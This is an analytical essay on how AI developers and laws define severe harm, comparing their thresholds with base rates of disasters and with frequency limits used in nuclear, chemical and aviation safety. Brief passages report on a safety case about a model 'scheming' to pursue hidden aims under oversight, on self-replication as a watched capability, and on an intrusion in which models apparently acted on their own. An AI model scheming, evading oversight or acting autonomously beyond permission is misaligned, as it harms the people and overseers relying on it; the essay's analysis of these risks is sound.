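A developer that takes precautions before a harm has occurred has little evidence to go on, so its measures are more likely to be useless or counterproductive. Shah and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They respond by preparing for dangers that could arise from foreseeable improvements in AI and deferring more speculative ones until there is more evidence. They would therefore not work now on even a huge and unprecedented harm unless there was a plausible way for it to happen.

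### Choosing a date for "regular"

Suppose an AI-assisted attack blacks out a whole city, and ten years later such attacks happen every month. Read literally, the definition would count the first attack as a candidate for severe harm but exclude the later ones because they had become regular, so it would cover fewer kinds of harm as the damage grew.

The obvious repair is to read "regularly" as "regularly before the technology spread". Shah and colleagues don't specify a date, but their example, which compares self-driving cars with manually driven ones, fits this reading. Monthly blackouts would then never become ordinary just because AI had caused so many of them.

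Companies face the same choice when they assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The baseline can be fixed, such as the world of 2023, or it can move as new models come out. If a company accepted any model that added no more than 10% to the risk from the models already available, ten models in a row could each add 10% and pass, and the total risk would grow to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its original level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls this "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same danger and finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

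A fixed date has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If cheap drones made a certain kind of attack common, anyone using a baseline from before the drones would wrongly attribute the whole increase to AI. After a decade or two, nobody could estimate with much confidence how many attacks would have happened without AI.

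These reasons justify openly revising the baseline when something other than AI has changed, but not letting AI harm raise the baseline against which people judge it. Competition may force a company to accept more risk than it would like, but the company can admit that without reclassifying the harm as ordinary.

In practice, Google DeepMind does allow the comparison to change. Its framework lets it consider, when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, whether other public models have similar capabilities and few safeguards. If they do, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that several companies have similar provisions. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind's 2025 framework a lower score for defining risk tolerance partly because it permitted such comparisons. The provisions affect which risks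 are accepted and leave the definition of severe harm unchanged, but they could bring back the problem that a fixed date is meant to solve.

### How OpenAI separates newness from size

Frequency is a stand-in for several other properties. A harm can be rare (it seldom happens), new (it has not happened before, or not in this way), irreversible, or large, and these do not always go together:

| Event | Rare | New | Irreversible | Large |
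|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fatal car crash | No | No | Yes | No |
| A year of road deaths worldwide | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A natural pandemic as deadly as that of 1918 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A strange software fault, fixed within an hour | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An attack with a newly designed, highly lethal virus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The regularity test excludes the first two events. It doesn't distinguish among the other three, although one of them is trivial.

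OpenAI assesses most of these properties as separate criteria. Under its Preparedness Framework, it places a capability in its most closely watched group only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

The list includes newness instead of rarity, in a broad sense that covers old kinds of harm that have become cheaper or easier to cause. States have made chemical weapons for more than a century, so a chemical attack is not a new kind of event, but it would still be net new if a model enabled someone with only basic training to carry it out.

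OpenAI's framework also treats frequency in almost the opposite way to a literal reading of Google DeepMind's definition. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's "High" threshold is tied to the risk that known kinds of terrorist attack become more likely and more frequent. The increase in frequency is the danger, and it does not make the attacks less severe. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" threshold for new kinds of threat with "no ready precedent".

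Neither threshold depends on harm having occurred. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in August 2026, based on tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Shah and colleagues want this kind of precaution, and here outsiders can at least examine what triggers it.

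OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it meets all five criteria, which leaves out harm that is large and new but builds up slowly and can be remedied. The requirement to be measurable is practical, since a danger that is hard to test for can be just as large. OpenAI partly makes up for these gaps with a second group, "Research Categories", for capabilities that fail one or more criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. One example is a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help.

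The Frontier Model Forum lists similar reasons for treating some risks separately: added risk, large scale, a credible route to harm, and speed or irreversibility. This agreement is some evidence for the criteria, but it is not fully independent, because OpenAI and the Forum's other members wrote many of the policies that the list summarises.

### Who should set the line

Shah and colleagues say that where to draw the line between regular harm and existential risk "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide", and leave it to society's collective tolerance for risk. A reasonable argument for this is that a company profits from the systems whose risks it is judging, and the people who would suffer the harm have a better claim to decide how much is too much. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that deciding on acceptable risk requires public discussion.

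Barrett and colleagues encountered the practical difficulty when they reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, but it didn't define severe harm. The reviewers argued that, without a consensus in society, Google DeepMind had to say what scale of harm it meant, because outsiders cannot check a safety claim whose central term is undefined. They adopted their own definition, based on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale, of a single incident with more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

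Without an agreed definition of severe harm, nobody can say whether the review's counterexamples refute Google DeepMind's claim that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause it. Google DeepMind relies on this claim to argue that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples, the CrowdStrike update and Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 when its faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half that amount. Google DeepMind could reply that neither event significantly harmed humanity, and Shah and colleagues do call severe harm "a very high bar".

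The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. Some of their demands would be excessive for a research paper, but the demand for a definition is reasonable either way.

This definition is also compatible with letting society decide how much harm is acceptable. A company can say "this model cannot cause an incident that kills more than 100 people" without claiming that 100 deaths are acceptable. It could also assess the model against several thresholds, which would help because public bodies disagree on where to set them. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions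 of pounds of damage. The glossary that Google DeepMind added to its framework in April 2026 defines the company's capability thresholds in terms of "severe" and "significant" harm, but defines neither word.

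## How often ordinary events cross the AI thresholds

Storms, crashes and fires that don't involve AI cross California's thresholds every year. In the United States, about two events a year kill more than 50 people, and about 20 weather disasters a year cost at least $1 billion. A law with these thresholds would cover all of these events if it considered only the size of the harm.

### Events that kill more than 50 people

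Between 2016 and 2025, at least 21 single events in the United States killed more than 50 people each. Weather and wildfires caused 17 of them, including Hurricane Maria in 2017 and the Hawaii fires of 2023. The other four were the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, the 2021 collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, the 2022 deaths of 53 migrants in a lorry in San Antonio, and the 2025 collision of an airliner with a helicopter near Washington. The count excludes epidemics and drug deaths, which build up over months or years.

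That is 2.1 events a year. If such events happen independently at a steady average rate, written λ (lambda), the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ). The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − e^(−λ) = 1 − e^(−2.1) ≈ 88%

Eight of the ten years did have at least one such event. There were none in 2019 or 2020 and five in 2021. The assumption that the events are independent is rough, because a bad hurricane season can bring several.

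The rate also depends on which events are a fair comparison for AI incidents. Accidents and attacks are arguably closer to them than storms are, and the four listed above give a rate of 0.4 a year, or a 33% chance of at least one in a given year. Industrial accidents of this size are rarer still, and none at an American mine, factory or building site has killed more than 50 people since scaffolding collapsed at a West Virginia power station in 1978. All these counts are a little low for California's threshold, because its law counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

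Worldwide figures are less complete. EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026), the yearly review of a disaster database at the University of Louvain in Belgium, covers 358 natural disasters in 2025. The ten deadliest each killed at least 238 people and together caused 11,375 of the year's 16,607 deaths. The other 348 disasters killed 5,232 people, so at most 102 of them can have killed more than 50 people each (5,232 / 51). Between 10 and 112 natural disasters therefore killed more than 50 people in 2025. The review omits attacks and accidents, such as the Air India crash that killed 260 people in June 2025.

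### Events that cost more than $1 billion

Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* lists 453 events from 1980 to September 2026 that each did at least $1 billion in damage. Together they cost more than $3.2 trillion. NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, kept this record for decades but stopped supporting it in May 2025 because of federal cuts, according to its *U.S. Billion-dollar Weather and Climate Disasters, 1980*. Climate Central, a non-profit research group, took over that July with the same method and lead scientist.

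The yearly counts in Climate Central's *Time Series* add up to 202 events from 2016 to 2025, or 20.2 a year. At that rate, a year without one is practically impossible. The last year without one was 1987. The record doesn't match California's wording exactly, because it includes business interruption and the cost of fighting wildfires, which may not be "damage to, or loss of, property", and it leaves out earthquakes.

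Most of these disasters kill few people. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Deadliest Billion Dollar Natural Disasters in US History* (2022) reported that of the 332 NOAA had recorded by 2022, 190 killed fewer than 10 people and only 24 killed 100 or more. The 23 events of 2025 killed an estimated 276 people in total, according to Climate Central's *2025 in review* (2026). Disasters that kill many people can also fall below the billion-dollar threshold. Climate Central lists no billion-dollar flood for 2025, although floods in central Texas killed more than 130 people that July.

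Ordinary events therefore cross California's dollar threshold nearly ten times as often as its death threshold, although the law treats the two as alternatives.

Nobody keeps a comparable public record of large cyber losses. Four cyberattacks or thefts between 2017 and 2025 clearly cost more than $1 billion:

- NotPetya, destructive software that spread worldwide in 2017 and did about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate
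- the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American medical payments firm, which cost its parent company about $3 billion
- the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025
- the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which halted the carmaker's production and cost the British economy £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber events

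Four events in nine years is 0.44 a year, or a 36% chance of at least one in any year. The true rate is probably higher. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 also cost more than $1 billion, but it was an accident. Much of the loss from the outage and the Jaguar Land Rover attack was lost business, and it is unclear how much of that a court would treat as loss of property.

### How the count falls as the threshold rises

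An exceedance curve gives the number of events per year that are at least as large as a given size. For many kinds of disaster, the upper part of the curve roughly follows a power law:

N(x) = N(x₀) × (x/x₀)^(−a)

N(x) is the yearly number of events of size *x* or larger, and x₀ is a size whose yearly number is known. The exponent *a* sets how quickly N(x) falls as *x* increases. A small *a* means a heavy tail, in which very large events are not much rarer than large ones.

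The American record gives a rough value of *a* for costs. NOAA's *2024*, the agency's last full-year review, counts 403 events since 1980. Four of them, all hurricanes, cost more than $100 billion in NOAA's list of the costliest storms. Raising the threshold a hundredfold cuts the count by a factor of about 100, so *a* is about 1. Starting from the recent rate of 20.2 a year at $1 billion, a tenfold rise in the threshold gives

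N($10 billion) = 20.2 × 10^(−1) ≈ 2.0 events a year

This rate is close to the rate at which events in the United States kill more than 50 people. If California's legislature had wanted events to cross its two thresholds equally often, a damage threshold of about $10 billion would have matched the 50-death threshold better than $1 billion does.

Raising the threshold another tenfold, to $100 billion, gives 0.2 events a year, or two in a decade. Three hurricanes (Harvey, Maria and Ian) passed that mark between 2016 and 2025, which is close to the estimate. But the estimate of *a* is imprecise because it is based on four hurricanes. Allowing for chance alone, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.3. Across that range, between one and three events a year would cross a $10 billion threshold.

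For deaths, the exponent varies greatly with the type of disaster. In *Scaling Laws for Natural Disaster Fatalities*, Nishenko and Barton (1995) fitted power laws to twentieth-century American disasters and found exponents of 0.4 to 0.6 for earthquakes and hurricanes and 1.3 to 1.4 for floods and tornadoes. Raising the threshold tenfold leaves about a third of the events if the exponent is 0.5, but fewer than one in twenty if it is 1.35.

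Nishenko and Barton estimated that a hurricane would kill at least 10 people every two years and at least 1,000 every 16 years. For floods, the intervals were six months and 250 years. A threshold of 1,000 deaths would therefore exclude nearly all floods that kill at least 10 people but include one in eight such hurricanes. The hurricane estimate implies about two storms with at least 1,000 deaths in the 30 years after 1995, which matches the two that occurred, Katrina and Maria.

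Too few large AI disasters have happened to fit a curve to them. If many copies of a system can fail together, the curve for AI may be closer to the one for hurricanes, and a high threshold would then exclude fewer events than its size suggests.

The power law also narrows the estimates of the worldwide counts. Ten natural disasters each killed at least 238 people in 2025, so about 22 killed at least 50 if *a* is 0.5, and about 48 did if *a* is 1. The ten costliest disasters that year each did at least $4.1 billion in damage, so about 41 would have done at least $1 billion if *a* is 1.

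The same methods work for the much higher thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if "thousands" of deaths again means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion:

| Threshold | Place | Ordinary events a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths | United States | 2.1 | 88% |
| More than 50 deaths | World, natural disasters | About 20 to 50 | Almost 100% |
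| $1 billion | United States, weather | 20.2 | Almost 100% |
| $1 billion | World, natural disasters | About 40 | Almost 100% |
| 2,000 deaths | United States | 0.08 | 8% |
| 2,000 deaths | World, natural disasters | 2 (in 2025) | 86% |
| $200 billion | United States, weather | 0.02 to 0.1 | 2% to 10% |
| $200 billion | World, natural disasters | About 0.2 | About 20% |

The American figure for 2,000 deaths comes from two events since 2001, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Maria. Maria's official toll was 64 until researchers compared deaths after the storm with the normal number and estimated about 2,975. The revised toll crosses OpenAI's threshold as well as California's, which the original toll would barely have crossed.

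The rates for $200 billion events are the least certain. The lower rate comes from the American record, in which only Hurricane Katrina has reached that level, and the higher one comes from the power law. The worldwide rate is extrapolated from a single year in which the costliest event, a group of wildfires in the United States, did $53 billion in damage. An event at OpenAI's financial threshold would cost about as much as all the world's natural disasters in an average year, which total $215 billion according to EM-DAT.

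### Why an average misleads

Natural disasters in EM-DAT's 2025 figures killed an average of 46 people (16,607 / 358), just under California's threshold, but this average makes the threshold look far easier to cross than it is. The ten deadliest disasters account for two-thirds of the deaths, and the other 348 killed an average of 15 people.

Averages over many years are unreliable too. According to EM-DAT's *2024 Disasters in Numbers*, natural disasters killed an average of 65,566 people a year from 2004 to 2023. The average for 2005 to 2024 is 57,429, or 12% lower. Most of the drop probably comes from leaving out 2004, the year of the Indian Ocean tsunami, though EM-DAT also revises its figures for past years.

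A ten-year average can be lower still. ASIS's *Global Natural Disaster Damage Topped $220 Billion in 2025* (2026) gives the insurer Munich Re's ten-year average as 17,800 deaths a year. That is less than a third of EM-DAT's figure. Munich Re and EM-DAT count somewhat differently, but their death totals for 2025 are within 4% of each other. Much of the gap probably comes from the 2008 cyclone in Myanmar and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, which each killed more than 100,000 people and happened before Munich Re's ten-year period.

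The exponent explains why this happens. When *a* is 1, disasters that kill 100 to 1,000 people contribute about as many deaths in total as those that kill 1,000 to 10,000, because the smaller disasters are ten times as common and a tenth as deadly. When *a* is below 1, the larger disasters contribute more. If the power law held for disasters of any size, the average death toll would be infinite for any *a* of 1 or less. The number of people in danger limits the death toll and keeps the average finite, but a record of a few decades may not contain the disasters that determine most of that average.

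Anyone setting a threshold should ask how many events cross it each year. Ten years of data give a good estimate for a threshold that 20 events a year cross. At $200 billion, the count rests on one or two events, so the data support only a range.

### How a fixed dollar threshold drifts

The threshold in California's law is $1 billion, with no adjustment for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, damage that costs $744 million today will cost $1 billion in ten years. With *a* at 1, the yearly number of weather disasters above the threshold would rise from 20 to 27 over that time, even if the weather did not change. If the value of property at risk also grew by 2% a year after inflation, the number would reach 33.

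Hurricane Katrina shows how inflation can affect whether an event crosses a fixed dollar threshold. It did about $125 billion in damage in 2005 prices. 24/7 Wall St. gave the cost as $186.3 billion in 2022, and NOAA later listed it as $200 billion. The 2005 figure is well short of "hundreds of billions", but the same destruction now would arguably qualify.

Over the long run, growing wealth has probably done more than rising prices to push events over a fixed dollar threshold. Climate Central's *Summary Statistics* shows that in the 1980s the US had an average of 3.3 weather disasters a year that cost at least $1 billion, and the yearly counts for 2020 to 2025 average 23. Both figures account for inflation. Climate Central attributes the increase to a mixture of more property in dangerous places, easily damaged buildings, and changes in some kinds of extreme weather.

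A legislature could correct for inflation by linking the threshold to a price index. Correcting for rising wealth is harder to justify, since losing a house is just as bad when other people have built more houses. Inflation doesn't affect a threshold for deaths, although population growth slowly makes it easier to cross.

### What the causal condition already excludes

One objection to all these comparisons is that none of the 202 weather disasters or the 21 deadly events would qualify under California's law, or under the New York and Illinois laws that copied its definition. These laws count harm only if it comes through one of the listed causes, all of which involve a frontier model.

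The objection is correct, and it weakens the usual argument for a high threshold. If an incident counts only when a frontier model caused it by acting in one of the listed ways, the base rate of ordinary events is zero by definition. Lowering the threshold from 50 casualties to 5 would not add any storms, crashes or building collapses. A high threshold would be needed to exclude ordinary harm only if the causal condition failed to exclude it.

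Some of the listed causes rarely produce mass casualties, even counting events in which no model took part. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 injured thousands of people but killed fewer than 20. Governments at war have carried out most of the chemical attacks that killed more than 50 people, such as those in Syria in 2013 and 2017.

No publicly known event has crossed either of California's thresholds through a listed cause, but models large enough to be covered have existed for only about two years. That is too short a record to show that AI will rarely cause such harm. If such events happened 1.5 times a year on average, there would still be a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of seeing none in two years.

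So a threshold of 50 casualties needs some other justification, and the best one is that it limits how many scenarios a developer has to plan for. If harm from AI followed a power law with an exponent between 0.5 and 1, lowering the threshold from 50 to 5 would produce 3 to 10 times as many qualifying events. That could justify a high threshold for planning, where each scenario takes months of testing, but not for reporting, where a few extra reports would take little work.

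California's own reporting rules fit this reasoning. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. The legislature evidently did not expect this to produce many reports of ordinary accidents, since the words "loss of control of a frontier model" exclude them.

The EU's definition of a serious incident depends even more on causation. About three million people die in the United States every year and nearly five million in the EU, so a threshold of one death excludes almost nothing by itself. Only the requirement that an AI system led to the death, "directly or indirectly", narrows the definition. That requirement is much looser than California's list, and regulators will often have to decide case by case whether a death meets it.

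### Where the causal condition leaks

The condition works well for murder and nerve gas but less well for financial crime. California's list of crimes includes theft, "including theft by false pretense", which means obtaining property by lying. The FBI's internet crime centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, most of them from fraud, so ordinary criminals cause $1 billion in losses across all their victims about every three weeks.

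The law doesn't count all these losses together, because the loss must arise from a single incident. The FBI's total came from about 860,000 complaints, with an average loss of about $19,000, and almost none of those cases would come near the threshold alone. But the law does not define when many small thefts count as one incident. Suppose a criminal gang sets an AI agent to run romance scams and leaves it alone for a year. The agent will never reach $1 billion if each victim is a separate incident, but if the whole campaign is one incident, it would reach that threshold with just 6% of the losses that the FBI recorded in 2024.

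Some of that 6% would be fraud that people would otherwise have committed themselves. If the agent only replaced human swindlers, total losses might not rise, yet they would now count as a catastrophe under the law. If a legitimate business used a sales agent that misdescribed a $100 product to ten million customers, the agent would take $1 billion from them. But theft requires an intent to defraud, and it is unclear how a court would look for one in a model.

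A cyberattack, however, can exceed the damage threshold and still not count, because the law covers it only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. Expert-level help from a model counts for biological and chemical weapons but not for hacking. If the attackers of Jaguar Land Rover had used a model to find weaknesses and write their software but directed the operation themselves, the attack would probably have fallen outside the definition, even though it cost more than twice the threshold.

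This exclusion keeps ordinary harm out. Hackers now use AI as routinely as other programmers do, so a law that counted every attack in which a model had helped would soon count nearly all of them. On the figures above, it would pick up billion-dollar attacks at a rate of at least 0.44 a year, most of which might have happened anyway. But the exclusion also leaves out any attack that succeeded only because a model helped. Asking whether the attackers could have succeeded without the model would better separate those attacks from ordinary ones, though investigators will often struggle to answer.

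As agents improve, it will also become harder to tell whether a person had "meaningful" oversight of an attack. Someone who picks a target and checks the results a week later has some oversight, but the law does not specify whether that is enough. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was easier to classify, since OpenAI's models acted on their own, and it did far less than $1 billion in damage.

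Clear definitions of "single incident" and "meaningful" oversight would help more than raising the dollar threshold, which would fix neither problem. A year-long fraud campaign could pass even $10 billion if investigators grouped enough victims together, and the law would still not cover an attack with a human in charge, whatever the threshold. Until those definitions exist, a high dollar threshold has some value in keeping out ordinary fraud. That reason doesn't support the threshold of 50 deaths and injuries, because hardly any ordinary killing could involve the listed causes.

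## Scales that set an allowed frequency for each level of harm

Regulators of nuclear reactors, chemical plants and aircraft accept that nobody can rule out a large accident completely, so they often set a limit on how frequently they would tolerate an accident of each size. They then ask the operator to show that its plant or aircraft stays within that limit. California's threshold of more than 50 casualties doesn't include a frequency limit.

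### Farmer's curve and the F-N curve

F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed this approach in 1967 for deciding where to build reactors. Designers at the time planned for a "maximum credible accident", the worst they thought could happen, and set aside anything worse. Farmer objected that no sharp line separates credible accidents from incredible ones. He plotted the frequency of accidents against the amount of radioactive iodine they would release, and drew a sloping line across the graph. Accidents below the line were acceptable, and those above it needed better safeguards.

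If Farmer had cared only about the average release per year, he would have allowed a release ten times as large one-tenth as often. His line was steeper, so a release ten times as large had to be about 30 times rarer. In *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, Momal treats this as a form of risk aversion and tries to measure it in a panel of nuclear safety professionals, whose answers tended to confirm Farmer's view. That is weak evidence of what the public wants, since the panel came from an industry that Farmer's thinking had helped to shape.

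Later regulators mostly measured harm by deaths instead of by the release. On an F-N curve, N is a number of deaths and F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. It is an exceedance curve, like the one for ordinary disasters, but engineers usually have to calculate it because a single plant has too few large accidents to count. They list the possible accidents, estimate the frequency and death toll of each, and add up the frequencies of those that would kill at least N people.

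Suppose a chemical plant could have three accidents: a fire that kills 2 people (once in 1,000 years), an explosion that kills 20 (once in 10,000 years) and a toxic cloud that kills 200 (once in a million years). For N = 20, both the explosion and the cloud count, so

F = 1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 0.000101 a year

which is about once in 9,900 years. For N = 200, only the cloud counts, and F is one in a million.

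### The British and Dutch limits

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published a limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats the risk of such an accident as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The limit applies to a single industrial activity, such as one company's chemical site or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. An operator within the limit must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

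TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives the Dutch limit for an industrial site as F < 10^(−3)/N². HSE gives a limit only at 50 deaths, so the British column below extends it on the assumption that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times rarer.

| Deaths (N or more) | British limit, extended from 50 | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
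| 50 | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 2.5 million years |
| 100 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a billion years |

At 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is 500 times stricter than the British one. The imaginary chemical plant is well within the British limit, but its risk of killing 20 or more people is 40 times what the Dutch limit allows. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* reports that regulators' limits span a factor of more than 100, and questions the merit of one as strict as the Dutch limit.

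HSE based the British criterion on a decision about Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to several large industrial sites. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. The criterion therefore reflects what politicians accepted at one place, and the passage that sets it out gives no separate reason for choosing 50 deaths. HSE also warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Anyone who used HSE's figure to justify California's 50 would have to explain why AI is more like a chemical works than a dam.

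The steeper slope of the Dutch limit expresses an aversion to large accidents. If an accident with 100 deaths were simply ten times as bad as one with 10, a regulator could allow it one-tenth as often. The Dutch limit allows it only one-hundredth as often. The slope makes sense if society should limit the variation in its yearly death toll as well as the average. Suppose there are 1,000 sites, each with a yearly probability *p* of an accident that kills N people. The standard deviation of the national death toll, a measure of how much it varies from year to year, is approximately N × √(1,000*p*). In one Dutch proposal that TU Delft describes, the average toll plus three standard deviations must stay below a national allowance. With an allowance of 3, and leaving out the average because it is small when N is large,

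3 × N × √(1,000*p*) ≤ 3

which rearranges to *p* ≤ 10^(−3)/N². This explains the slope better than it explains the number, since another allowance or another count of sites would have given a different constant.

There are reasons to weight one large accident more heavily than many small ones that kill as many people in total. A town can lose its doctors, its employer and its confidence in the authorities at once, and hospitals that can treat ten burn victims may not be able to treat a thousand. But a person who dies alone loses as much as a person who dies with 99 others, and money that a regulator makes a company spend on preventing a rare disaster can't be spent on preventing more numerous small accidents. *How safe is safe enough?* finds that Dutch limits for chemical hazards give extra weight to large death tolls, while the country's cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count every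 death equally.

Neither country enforces its limit rigidly. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, British policy is not to enforce reductions for risks that are a concern only because many people could die together. According to NIPV's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, the Dutch limit is an "orientation value" that authorities may exceed if they justify it. The Netherlands has since stopped requiring the curve. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), written by Dutch safety officials before the new law took effect, describes a switch to mapped zones where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Authorities must still consider the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten or more people, but they can use the zones for this instead of calculating a frequency.

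### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aircraft designers work with a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each failure that would be catastrophic. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, traces the number to the British authorities who certified Concorde in the 1960s and wrote the airworthiness rules that followed:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
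2. They estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents, which gives one per 10 million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share.

In one line:

10^(−6) × 0.1 / 100 = 10^(−9) per flight hour

The British authorities derived this threshold from a base rate. They looked at how often aircraft already crashed and required that the systems of a new aircraft not make that record worse.

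The number is now the strictest step on a scale that ties each class of severity to an allowed frequency:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, or discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
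| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Two of the three inputs were rough guesses, and the result depends on both. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions instead of 100, and each occurred as often as the limit allows, they would cause one accident per million hours, which was the original estimate for all causes combined. The number of accidents also depends on the size of the fleet. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 15 million hours. With 100 conditions all at the limit, it would average 1.5 catastrophes a year (15 million × 10^(−7)), which would be unacceptable.

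In practice, most conditions are presumably far below the limit. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. If experience shows that a failure can happen, the agency does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient. It says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed under the whole system have been acceptably safe.

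The limit therefore no longer follows the base rate. Airliners now have fatal accidents far less often than once per million flight hours, so repeating the three steps with current data would give a stricter limit. The number is also used for aircraft with no accident record of their own. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

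### The 737 MAX and the wrong severity class

A frequency limit protects people only if engineers put each failure in the right class. Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. On flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, faulty readings from one sensor on each aircraft repeatedly triggered MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

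Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the classification in 2019 and found that it depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement of the tail and counter it quickly. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced that movement but not the other, confusing warnings that a faulty sensor would cause at the same time. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic.

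On the scale above, a major failure may happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, so classing a failure too low loosens its numerical limit. It can also remove the ban on single failures, which serves as a backup to that limit. MCAS took its readings from one sensor at a time, a design that would have been very hard to defend if Boeing had correctly classed the failure as catastrophic.

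The first crash was strong evidence of the mistake. The MAX fleet had flown for less than a million hours, so a failure that met the one-in-a-billion limit would have had less than a 0.1% chance of occurring by then. After that crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and reminded pilots of the correct procedure.

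In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can respond in time, and to consider what happens if they respond wrongly or not at all. It still doesn't ask them to estimate the probability of pilot error, because it considers such estimates infeasible. If the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, manufacturers may assume that the crew will succeed. This is more careful than what Boeing did, but the numerical limit that applies still depends partly on a judgement about how people will respond. AI developers make a similar judgement when they treat an agent's error as minor because they expect a human reviewer to catch it.

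### Reactors compared with meteorites

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, estimated the frequency of reactor accidents by breaking them into chains of failures, such as a burst pipe followed by a pump that doesn't start. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the team. The study's executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with other dangers. It put the chance that an accident at any of them would kill 1,000 or more people at one in a million a year, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many.

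The comparison was memorable but misleading. It included deaths soon after an accident but left out later deaths from cancer, which could be far more numerous. Comparing an uncertain calculation with a danger that most people dismiss also made the calculation look more certain than it was. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its margins of error and that the summary described the full report poorly. In January 1979, two months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the Commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

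The study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and later experience gives a rough check on that figure. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so, which implied about 0.7 accidents. There had been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima (counted as one accident, though three cores melted there). If the estimate had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. This suggests that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors, but it doesn't prove the estimate wrong for the American reactors in the study, since Chernobyl's design was very different from theirs.

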